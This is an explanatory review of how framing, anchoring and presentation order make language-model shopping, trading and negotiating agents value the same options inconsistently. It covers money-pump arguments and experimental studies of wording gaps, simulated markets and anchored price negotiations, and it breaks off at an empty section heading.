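# Framing, anchoring and inconsistent valuation in language-model agents that trade or negotiate

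## What consistent choice means and how inconsistency could cost an agent money

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes actions as well as writing replies. A shopping agent can search for a product, fill the cart, enter delivery and payment details, and check out. Researchers have also had such agents sell goods and haggle over prices. An agent acts for a person or firm, called its principal, whose money is at stake.

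Consumers got these agents only recently and so far trust them with little money. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025 came to $40 billion. Agent use is growing, though. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a live count from the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, put agent orders around that weekend at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Many more people want advice from an AI than want it to pay. Bisaha's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a trade-association figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping, while Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that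 only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online shops accept the agents and others, including Amazon, block them.

### Terms for choices and bargains

A consistent agent makes the same choice whenever it is offered the same outcomes, however a seller describes or arranges them. Its choices also fit a single ranking, so if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, it also prefers tea to cocoa. Economists call this property transitivity.

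Presentation can change an agent's choice in several ways. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words, as when an agent buys minced beef labelled "90% lean" but not the same beef labelled "10% fat". Anchoring occurs when a number seen earlier pulls a later judgement or price towards it. For example, a buying agent settles at $80 for a used bicycle when the seller opens at $100, but at $95 for the same bicycle when the seller opens at $150. An order effect is a change in choice caused only by the position or sequence of the options. An agent shows this effect if it picks whichever of two kettles is at the top of the page.

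In bargaining, a reservation price is the worst price a buyer or seller would still accept. If the buyer would pay at most $100 for the bicycle and the seller would accept no less than $60, those amounts are their reservation prices. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement. Surplus is what each side gains relative to its reservation price. At a price of $75, the buyer's surplus is $25 and the seller's is $15. The total surplus is $40 at any price in the zone.

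### A money pump in dollars

An agent that prefers item A to item B, B to C, and C to A has circular preferences. Suppose it holds A and $10, and will pay $1 to exchange any item for one it prefers. A trader who holds B and C can then offer it three trades.

| Offer | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Agent's cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
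| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

The agent accepts every swap because each one gives it something it prefers. It ends with the item it started with and $3 less, while the trader has B and C back, plus the $3. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts each trade but ends with what it started with and less money. The trader can then repeat the series, and the agent's preferences give it no reason to refuse until its cash runs out.

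An agent whose prices shift from one trade to the next can suffer the same kind of loss even if its preferences are not circular. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples, however much she values oranges. Changes in wording can cause a similar loss. An agent that buys a lamp for $12 when the description is flattering and sells it for $10 when the description is drab loses $2 each round to whoever writes the descriptions.

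Economists use the idea to measure how inconsistent a shopper is. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods, here called bread and milk. When bread costs $1 and milk costs $2, a buyer takes one unit of bread and two of milk. Later, when the prices are swapped, the buyer takes two units of bread and one of milk. Each basket costs $5 on the day it is chosen and would have cost $4 on the other day. A middleman who each day sells the buyer the chosen basket for $5 and buys the other basket for $4 makes $2 over the two days and ends with the same stock.

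Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a middleman can extract this way equals the smallest amount the buyer could have overpaid, across all the tastes the buyer might have. In the long run, a middleman who knows only how often each price and each basket comes up can extract as much as one who foresees every purchase. But the researchers' test is strict, and a buyer can fail it while still following a stable ranking within a budget.

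*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) uses a weaker test and a related index, the share of spending within a cycle of contradictory purchases that a middleman could take. For the bread-and-milk buyer, that share is $2 out of $10, or 20%. Kader applies the index to 396 households whose shop-scanner records contain such contradictions, so human shoppers are open to money pumps too. The index measures how much a middleman could have taken from these households and is not evidence that one ever did.

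### From losses to consistency

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that self-improving AI systems will try to make their behaviour approximate that of a rational economic agent. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, explains the reasoning. Omohundro considers a system exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy even if nobody else gains.

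Other agents have an incentive to look for such weaknesses and take money from whoever has them. Omohundro treats this as a force that pushes agents towards rational behaviour, much as competing species push one another in evolution. He grants that it acts only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. A system able to inspect and alter itself would also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet found, if the repair did not take too many resources.

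The process ends with an agent that behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Such an agent scores how desirable each outcome is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, an orange is worth two apples and a plum is worth half an apple. Someone offers the agent a coin flip in exchange for one apple, and the flip gives an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so the agent should accept.

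Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, also extends the money pump to choices under risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, and most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin flip added before it. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets either the sure million or the 90% chance, depending on a switch that starts at the sure million. Before the flip, a person with both preferences would pay a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin then landed tails, they would pay another penny to set it back. They would end up with the sure million, but two cents poorer than if they had left the switch alone. Yudkowsky calls a plan like this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does strictly better.

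Yudkowsky's claims are more careful than the essay's title suggests. Yudkowsky describes the demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs, and acknowledges that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. The demonstrations also don't establish which ranking an agent should have, since any consistent order of A, B and C would have saved the $3.

### Agents with gaps in their ranking

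The main objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023). In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that writers on AI safety often cite theorems under which an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, but that no such theorem exists.

The best-known candidate is the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that a preference for one option over another stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough risk of a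 worse outcome never outweighs a real improvement. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that breaks these conditions will lose anything. Showing that would take a money pump against violations of each condition, and Thornley argues that the pump against incomplete preferences fails.

An agent has a gap between two options when it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Thornley distinguishes gaps from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

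Suppose an agent holds the egg and a dollar. It has no preference against swapping them for the album, and afterwards none against swapping the album for the egg alone. If it makes both swaps, it loses a dollar. But its preferences never force it to make both, whereas the agent in the A–B–C circle could stop the pump only by refusing something it preferred. Thornley's agent needs only a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than what it gave up. No one can pump an agent with this rule through the gaps in its ranking. Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices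 to earlier ones.

One commenter on the essay replied with a short theorem. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no chain of swaps can return it to its starting point at a net cost, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. An agent without them can still have gaps in its preferences, and such an agent does not maximise expected utility.

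The dispute therefore does not change the $3 loss. Thornley shows that an agent nobody can pump need not have a complete ranking, so a shopping agent that cannot decide between two coats does not necessarily have a weakness that a seller can exploit. But the defence may be harder to use in practice than in theory. A shopping agent seldom knows what offers will follow, and one that keeps no record of earlier sessions cannot apply a rule about what it turned down in them.

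### Three claims that evidence can test

Without the theorems, the argument from exploitation rests on three empirical claims: the agent is inconsistent, someone profits from the inconsistency, and the loss leads to its being corrected. An agent can be inconsistent without anyone profiting from it, or lose money for years without anyone correcting the inconsistency.

Controlled comparisons can settle whether an inconsistency exists. An experimenter gives the same model the same options in two wordings or two orders and counts how often the choice changes. Researchers have also searched models' choices for circles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

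From here on, exploitation means a counterparty's gain that exists because the agent's choices vary with something that should not matter to its principal. This is narrower than Omohundro's usage, which also covers the driver going round in circles alone. To exploit an agent, the counterparty has to find the weakness, by design or by chance, control whatever triggers it, and be able to trade with the agent. Sellers write their own product descriptions and make their own opening offers, so they can easily use framing and anchoring. The three-swap circle looks much harder to run in an ordinary shop, since it requires a trader who will keep taking back what they have just sold.

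Repair is any change, by developers, users or the agent itself, that removes an inconsistency or the losses it causes. In Omohundro's account, the system that loses resources also repairs itself. With a shopping agent, the principal loses the money, the seller gains it, and the developer trains the model, so repair requires that someone notice the loss and that someone able to fix the cause care about it. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* adds that Omohundro's argument seems to assume an AI that is already rational enough to correct itself. If an inconsistency disappears between one version of a model and the next, experimenters also can't assume that exploitation prompted the change, because a general improvement in training may have removed it.

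### Weak bargaining

An agent that buys the bicycle for $95 has bargained badly, because its principal gets only $5 of the $40 surplus. But this is not a money pump, since the principal would have paid up to $100 and is better off than with no deal. It need not involve any inconsistency either. If the agent would pay $95 whatever the seller's opening offer and however the advertisement was worded, it is consistent but poor at bargaining. A seller who knows the market better, has more time, or lies about a rival buyer can out-bargain an agent with consistent preferences.

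To separate the two, an experimenter has to rerun the bargain with one irrelevant feature changed. The anchored buyer from earlier pays $80 after an opening demand of $100 and $95 after a demand of $150. The seller's reservation price is $60 both times, so the seller's surplus rises from $20 to $35. The extra $15 counts as exploitation because it arises only from the agent's price moving with the opening demand, while the original $20 is ordinary bargaining. An agent that pays $110 when its limit is $100 has made a different mistake by breaking its instructions, and the principal is worse off even if the agent would pay $110 every time.

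The feature does have to be irrelevant, and a seller's actions often carry information. A high opening price may be evidence of a better bicycle or a more stubborn seller, and a sensible buyer will consider that. Yudkowsky similarly notes that when an intelligent counterparty chooses one side of a bet, that choice is a reason to revise the odds. A price that moves with the opening offer is therefore clear evidence of anchoring only if the opening gave the agent no information, for instance because the experimenter drew it at random and the agent knew that. Telling the agent what the bicycle is worth isn't enough, since the opening may still be evidence of how low the seller will go.

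## Gains, losses and the reference point

One framing effect is that people often choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss rather than a gain. The usual explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they own now or what they paid. The wording of an offer can therefore change people's choices by moving the reference point.

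### The value function and the problem of 600 lives

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, give a standard form of the theory's value function. If x is the distance from the reference point, its value to the person is:

v(x) = x^σ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for a loss.

σ is usually below 1, so each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. λ measures loss aversion. When it is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose σ is 0.5 and λ is 2. A gain of $100 then has a value of 10, a gain of $150 has a value of about 12.2, and a loss of $100 has a value of −20. A person with these values refuses a coin flip that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails, because 0.5 × 12.2 − 0.5 × 20 is about −3.9, even though the flip would earn them $25 on average. This calculation uses plain probabilities, whereas the full theory replaces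 them with weights that typically exaggerate small chances.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme. But most choose the gamble when the same programmes are described by deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first, and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do.

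The curve of the value function produces this reversal. In the first wording the reference point is that everybody dies, so saving 200 people has a value of 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of 8.2. In the second wording the reference point is that everybody lives, so the certain loss of 400 has a value of −40 and the two-in-three chance of losing 600 has a value of −32.7. The gamble now looks less bad because the curve makes the step from 400 deaths to 600 matter less than the step from none to 200. Loss aversion doubles both losses, so it doesn't change their order. It matters when a single option mixes gains with losses, as the coin flip does.

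### Six models and the same choice in two wordings

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 four problems of this kind. The problems concerned a disease outbreak among 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm threatening 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option kept a third for certain and the gamble kept everything or nothing. The researchers wrote every problem in both wordings so that a difference between outbreaks and wildfires could not be mistaken for an effect of wording. They started a new conversation for each run and put the safe option in a random position. The models made 11,519 choices in November 2026.

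The researchers measured the wording gap, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. When given only the problem, all six models had large gaps in the direction usual for people, from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Nearly all the shift came from the loss wording. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording.

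In other runs, the model could first choose up to two, three or four of seven information cards to read. It chose them by name, such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and each card had one line about each option. The table gives the gap in percentage points at each limit.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
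| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

In 17 of the 18 combinations with cards, the gap was smaller than the same model's gap without them. But the researchers could be confident in only two of the 18 that the gap was under 10 points, their preset threshold for a gap too small to matter much in practice. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew again as the card limit rose from two to four.

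The smaller gaps may not mean that reading made the models less sensitive to wording. As Chandramouli and Gernand point out, most of the added details counted against the gamble. Its effects came later, it had worse side effects, and its failure harmed more people or property. The models also mostly opened the cards on reliability and the worst case. A model that leaned towards gambling under loss wording therefore read mainly reasons not to gamble, which would shrink the gap even if the wording still affected it just as much. The format also changed, from answering in one step without cards to first choosing which cards to read.

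The reserve fund problem most closely resembles an agent's work with its principal's money. With cards, GPT-4o-mini took the certain $200,000 in all 90 runs when the text described the outcomes as money preserved, but in only 19 of 90 when it described them as money lost. The other five models took it at least 86% of the time under either wording. The text gave the gamble's chance of success as between 10% and 50%. Switching to the gamble because of the wording is inconsistent whatever the odds, but its effect on the principal depends on them. At 30%, the gamble is worth $180,000 on average, so the principal loses $20,000 by the switch, while at 40% it is worth $240,000, so the principal gains $40,000.

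A counterparty who could describe the fund both ways might charge the agent to switch to the gamble and charge it again to switch back, like the trader who kept rewriting the lamp's description. Nobody has shown that this works. The experiment had no counterparty, and the models made no payments.

The size of the effect also depended on details of the text. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in deaths. Without that topic, their gaps were 3 points or less. The models may have recognised a famous textbook problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. The two wordings may also not mean quite the same thing, because "200 people are saved" does not specify what happens to the other 400. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by David Mandel in which the classic effect in people largely disappears once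 researchers allow for how people read such numbers. Paraphrases that kept the same numbers and kind of wording also changed some models' gaps, by up to 50 points without cards.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the original four problems to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they made safe choices 19 percentage points less often in the loss problems than in the gain problems. But this figure can't be compared with the models' gaps, because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always saw the gain problems first.

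### Reasoning models and conversational models

In a February 2026 study, Ge and colleagues compared models with people more closely. They gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States and 20 models, six of which were intermediate training stages of other models in the set. Their main finding was a difference between reasoning models and conversational models. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Conversational models answer directly, either because they lack that training or because the extended reasoning is switched off.

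The choices were plain gambles for money. One was between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The other two were between a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96, and between a 10% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $4. The researchers also presented each pair as losses and swapped the order of the options. Some prompts asked for a one-sentence explanation, some for a mathematical one, and some for none. In some versions, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs replaced the stated odds. This made 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times.

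The researchers compared all these choices with those of a simple calculator that always takes the higher expected payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the calculator's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to take the higher expected payoff.

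The order of the options barely affected the leading reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones, even though each question had only two options. People were much closer to the reasoning models in this respect. A later section covers the order of products in a shop, where an agent faces longer lists and more information about each item.

Ge and colleagues report the same pattern for gains and losses, with reasoning models almost unaffected and conversational models more affected than people. But unlike the problem of 600 lives, their test changes the outcomes themselves, so a sensible agent's choice should change too. The calculator takes an 80% chance of winning $5,000 over a certain $3,500, and takes a certain loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000. This reversal gets the highest score, but so does the opposite one, taking the certain gain and gambling to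 avoid the certain loss, which prospect theory predicts. Choosing at random scores just as high. People's good score is therefore compatible with prospect theory. The score falls when a model keeps choosing the same option, such as the certain one, for both gains and losses.

The evidence on reasoning models is firmer, because they usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff, however the researchers presented the options. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate loss aversion from how decisively a model chooses among losses, because none of the gambles mixes gains with losses.

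The split probably comes from training in mathematical reasoning. Ge and colleagues compared conversational versions of open models with versions trained for reasoning or mathematics, and found the split in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. When they fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices, the conversational Qwen3-30B was close to random among losses, while the reasoning version was almost perfectly predictable. Larger models were generally closer to the calculator, but size didn't make up for a lack of training in mathematical reasoning.

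In the Olmo models, the difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and the later stages had no systematic effect. Asking for mathematics at the time of the choice did not have the same benefit. Most models moved closer to the calculator when the prompt asked for one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The reasoning version in each pair has different training and also usually writes out more working before it answers, and comparing the pairs doesn't show how much each contributes.

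The advantage also shrinks when models see lists of past payoffs instead of stated odds. The conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models then moved much further from the calculator, while the leading reasoning models moved only moderately. This matters for a trading agent because it more often has a record of past prices than a table of probabilities.

### How the two results fit together

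The two studies agree where they overlap. Chandramouli and Gernand asked every model to answer directly, and two of their models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are among those that Ge and colleagues class as conversational. Gemini 2.5 Flash can think before it answers, but Chandramouli and Gernand switched this off, so its 27-point gap may not appear when the model is allowed to think.

Ge and colleagues' results don't show that reasoning models are immune to framing in the outbreak problem with 600 lives. In each of their gambles, one option has the higher expected payoff, so a model can choose by calculating the payoffs. In the outbreak problem, both options save 200 people on average, so the model has to choose on some other basis.

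In an August 2025 study, Payne tested ties of this kind on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking, and the reasoning model o3. Each scenario offered a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two points, so all three options were worth half a point on average. The scenarios were stories about sport, careers, business and international crises, each with a gain version and a loss version. The table shows the share of all models' choices that went to the safe option.

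| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

When facing a loss, the models took more risks in the championship and border-dispute stories, as prospect theory predicts, but fewer in the career story. Their choices changed little in the merger and trade-route stories, which are the closest to commerce. Reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect. On a scale where 2 is the largest possible shift towards risk, the championship story moved the reasoning model o3 by 1.64 and GPT-4o by 1.84. In the border dispute, Claude Sonnet 4 moved by 0.56 with thinking and 0.64 without.

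Payne's gain and loss versions differ in more than wording, though. The team in the championship game is tied in one version and 15 points behind in the other, with two minutes left. A guaranteed half point doesn't help a coach who is 15 points behind, so the models' choice of an all-out attack is sensible. The border dispute is a better test because both versions describe the same occupied land, although one calls it a threat and the other an opportunity.

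When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, the effect vanished. When the models were allowed to declare indifference, o3 did so in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both took the certain option every time in both versions. The stories may not be the only cause of the earlier shifts, because o3's working treats value as linear in points, apparently as the problem instructed, whereas the reversal in prospect theory comes from a curved value function. However, o3 also calculated the expected values in about 85% of the military scenarios, and its choices there still changed with the story. One explanation that fits both studies is that reasoning models follow the arithmetic when it favours an option and rely on the story when it does not.

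*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026) reports similar results from a much larger set of models, 82 from 11 families. Each model voted for option A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B die unless enough other people also choose it. One version of the prompt began with the individual's safety, and the other described what happens to everybody under each majority. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second.

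The families differed widely. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, Claude's went from 0% to 71%, and DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be chance. In an exploratory comparison, the share choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% in trials without visible thinking and from 0.3% to 25.4% in trials with it. The effect was about a third as large with thinking, but the two groups may not contain the same models. The vote is also an imperfect test of consistency, because a voter who cares about the group has to guess what other people will do, and if they have read the same prompt, its wording is a clue.

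### Purchase prices in a simulated market

A share owner's natural reference point is the price they paid. Prospect theory then predicts that owners sell winners too soon and hold losers too long. Suppose a share is $10 above its purchase price and will next rise or fall by $10 with equal probability. Under the value function given earlier, selling now has a value of 3.2 and waiting 2.2, so the owner sells. If the share is instead $10 below its purchase price, selling has a value of −6.3 and waiting −4.5, so the owner holds on and hopes to break even. The two shares may have identical prospects for a new buyer.

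In 1985, Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Researchers usually measure it in people by comparing the proportion of available gains that investors realize with the proportion of available losses they realize. The literature review in *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) cites three recent studies that found greater losses where the effect was stronger.

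Ouyang and Sui, in *Dissecting AI Trading* (April 2026), looked for the habit in agents run by 14 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They built a market with one kind of share and 20 trading periods, following a classic design for experiments with people. In most markets the same model ran all 20 agents, and in others two models ran 12 agents each.

Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash, which earned 5% interest per period. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and at the end the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore always worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14, and the experimenters told the agents this in the prompt. In each period the agents wrote their plans, forecast prices and placed orders. A computer then set the single price at which the most shares would trade.

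Ouyang and Sui estimated a regression of this form:

Sell = β × Gain + fixed effects + error.

"Sell" is 1 if the agent tried to sell more shares than it tried to buy in that period, and 0 otherwise. "Gain" is 1 if the last market price was above the agent's average purchase price. The fixed effects remove stable differences between agents and, in the fuller versions of the regression, between periods and runs of the market. The coefficient β is then the change in the probability of selling associated with holding a gain.

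Across some 65,000 observations, an agent with a gain was between 1.6 and 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller. β was 0.050 in the simplest version of the regression and 0.039 with all the fixed effects. Controlling for the agent's own price forecasts lowered these estimates to 0.016 and 0.033. Ouyang and Sui call the effect pronounced, but although it is statistically clear, the change in behaviour is small. They also write that it persists across all their models, although the regression pools the models together. In markets run entirely by DeepSeek V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, the price barely left 14, so the agents had almost no gains or losses to react to and could hardly have shown the effect.

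Ouyang and Sui did not measure whether the habit reduced the agents' earnings, and their design makes such an effect hard to infer. They recorded the four starting shares as if each agent had bought them at 14, which is also what a share was worth. For an agent that had bought no others, a "gain" therefore meant that the market price was above 14. Selling a share worth 14 for 17 is good trading, and so is keeping it when the price is only 12. Selling might still be too early if the price climbed further, as it did in some markets where bubbles formed.

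The habit would be easier to recognise as a mistake in an agent that had bought four more shares at 20. Its average purchase price would be 17, so at a market price of 16 it would have a loss on paper. It should still sell, because each share is worth only 14 and holding on to avoid the loss would give up 2 units per share. Ouyang and Sui do not separate such cases from those in which selling a winner was the right decision. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged the habit made no statistically clear difference to the bubbles.

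### Simulations with loss aversion built in

In other simulated markets, loss aversion is part of the design. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) writes it into the prompts of its trading agents. The prompt for a strongly loss-averse trader includes a "core belief" that losses feel more painful than equal gains, and names the purchase price and recent highs and lows as reference points. An agent that refuses to sell at a loss under this prompt is following its instructions, so its behaviour is not evidence that the underlying model would do the same unprompted.

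Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, built the bias in less directly. They wanted to reproduce a pattern in real markets, where shares close to their all-time high tend to do worse afterwards, and suspected that loss aversion caused it. They let a language model decide whether certain traders would buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and quantity. They expected the model to have absorbed human habits from its training text. The prompt never mentions loss aversion, but it tells the model to behave as an investor and to explain its emotions. Up to five of these traders, who placed larger orders than the rest, joined a market of 1,000. The pattern appeared on average, but the results varied so much over five runs that the evidence is weak.

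A separate test from October 2025 covered single decisions, in which the model held 10 shares bought at 300 and saw a new price above or below that. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when the price was above 300 and at a record high, and in 85 when it was above 300 but had fallen from a higher peak. Hashimoto and colleagues read the difference as a sign that the peak had become a second reference point. When the price was below 300 and at a record low, GPT-4o bought more shares in 90 of 100 trials. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B also mostly sold after gains and bought after losses.

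This looks like a strong disposition effect, but the prompt discouraged the model from holding its shares, and the purchase price was 300 in every trial. Any price above the purchase price was therefore also high for that market. An agent that expected prices to return to 300 would also sell above 300 and buy below it, whatever it had paid. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give agents different purchase prices in the same market and see whether their orders differ.

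## Opening offers and anchoring in price negotiations

A buyer, unlike an agent that already owns a share, has no purchase price to judge an offer against, and often the first number it sees is the seller's asking price. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether sellers can raise the final price by starting with a higher asking price, as they can with human buyers.

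### The same apartment, negotiated twice

In one example from this August 2025 study, two copies of GPT-4o haggle over an apartment. The seller's target is $2,550 and the buyer's is $1,530, and neither prompt includes the other side's target. The researchers ran the negotiation once without advice on tactics, then again with a seller's prompt that contained an explanation of the anchoring effect and an instruction to open above the target price.

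| Turn | Ordinary seller | Seller with the anchoring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seller opens | $2,550 | $2,750 |
| Buyer counters | $1,530 | $1,530 |
| Seller | $2,300 | $2,650 |
| Buyer | $1,900 | about $1,900 |
| Seller | $2,150 | $2,450 |
| Buyer | accepts | accepts |

The buyer made the same counteroffers both times and then accepted the seller's third price. The seller with the anchoring prompt opened $200 higher and first conceded $100, while the ordinary seller first conceded $250. The seller with the anchoring prompt also discussed including utilities and making the lease more flexible, so part of the extra $300 may have paid for those.

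Takenami and colleagues ran 322 negotiations like this in each condition. They took 161 listings, with both sides' target prices, from a dataset of bargaining over classified advertisements, and used each listing twice with different personalities for the agents. The buyer's personality had no measurable effect on how much the anchoring prompt cost the buyer. The buyer's prompt gave a target price and allowed the buyer to go higher, with no set limit, if the item was really good or came with perks.

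To score the results, the researchers therefore had to supply reservation prices themselves. They divided the gap between the two targets in the ratio 3:4:3, which puts the buyer's limit 30% of the way down from the seller's target and the seller's limit 30% of the way up from the buyer's. The apartment's gap is $1,020, so the buyer's limit is $2,244 and the seller's is $1,836. Each side's utility at a given price is then:

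buyer's utility = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − buyer's target)

seller's utility = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (seller's target − seller's limit)

A side scores 1 if it gets its target and 0 if it settles at its limit. At $2,150 the buyer scores (2,244 − 2,150) ÷ 714, or about 0.13. At $2,450 it scores about −0.29. Takenami and colleagues call the difference between these scores, here 0.42, the buyer's susceptibility to anchoring. The buyer never saw the limit of $2,244, so the negative score doesn't mean that it disobeyed its principal.

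### Average losses and the effect of a warning

In a third condition, the seller had the anchoring prompt and the buyer's prompt warned about anchoring. The table gives the buyer's average utility when the same model played both sides.

| Model | Ordinary seller | Anchoring prompt | Anchoring prompt, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
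| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant. One point of utility equals 70% of the gap between the two targets, so the anchoring prompt raised the price by about 26% of that gap for GPT-4o and 44% for Llama 3. For the apartment, that would be about $260 and $450. Results for single items varied a lot, partly because some gaps were tiny. In one negotiation over a stool, the targets were $15 and $13.

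The warning recovered about a sixth of GPT-4o's loss and about half of Qwen2.5's. These gains are modest given that the warning revealed the tactic and also instructed the buyer to keep its own target in mind, consider a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price.

The buyers' reported satisfaction hardly fell when anchoring left them with worse deals. After each negotiation, both agents answered 16 questions about their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. On average, GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers were slightly more satisfied after the anchored negotiations, and GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 buyers were at most slightly less satisfied. The apartment buyer rated its outcome 4 instead of 5 when it paid $2,450, but rated the process and the relationship higher. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer counts a large concession from a high opening offer as a success.

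A model's answers to such a questionnaire are weak evidence of anything like satisfaction, and GPT-4o gave noticeably higher marks when the researchers later showed it the same dialogues and asked again. But the answers are useful in practice because they show that a principal can't rely on asking the agent how the negotiation went to reveal an inflated price.

### Reasoning models as buyers

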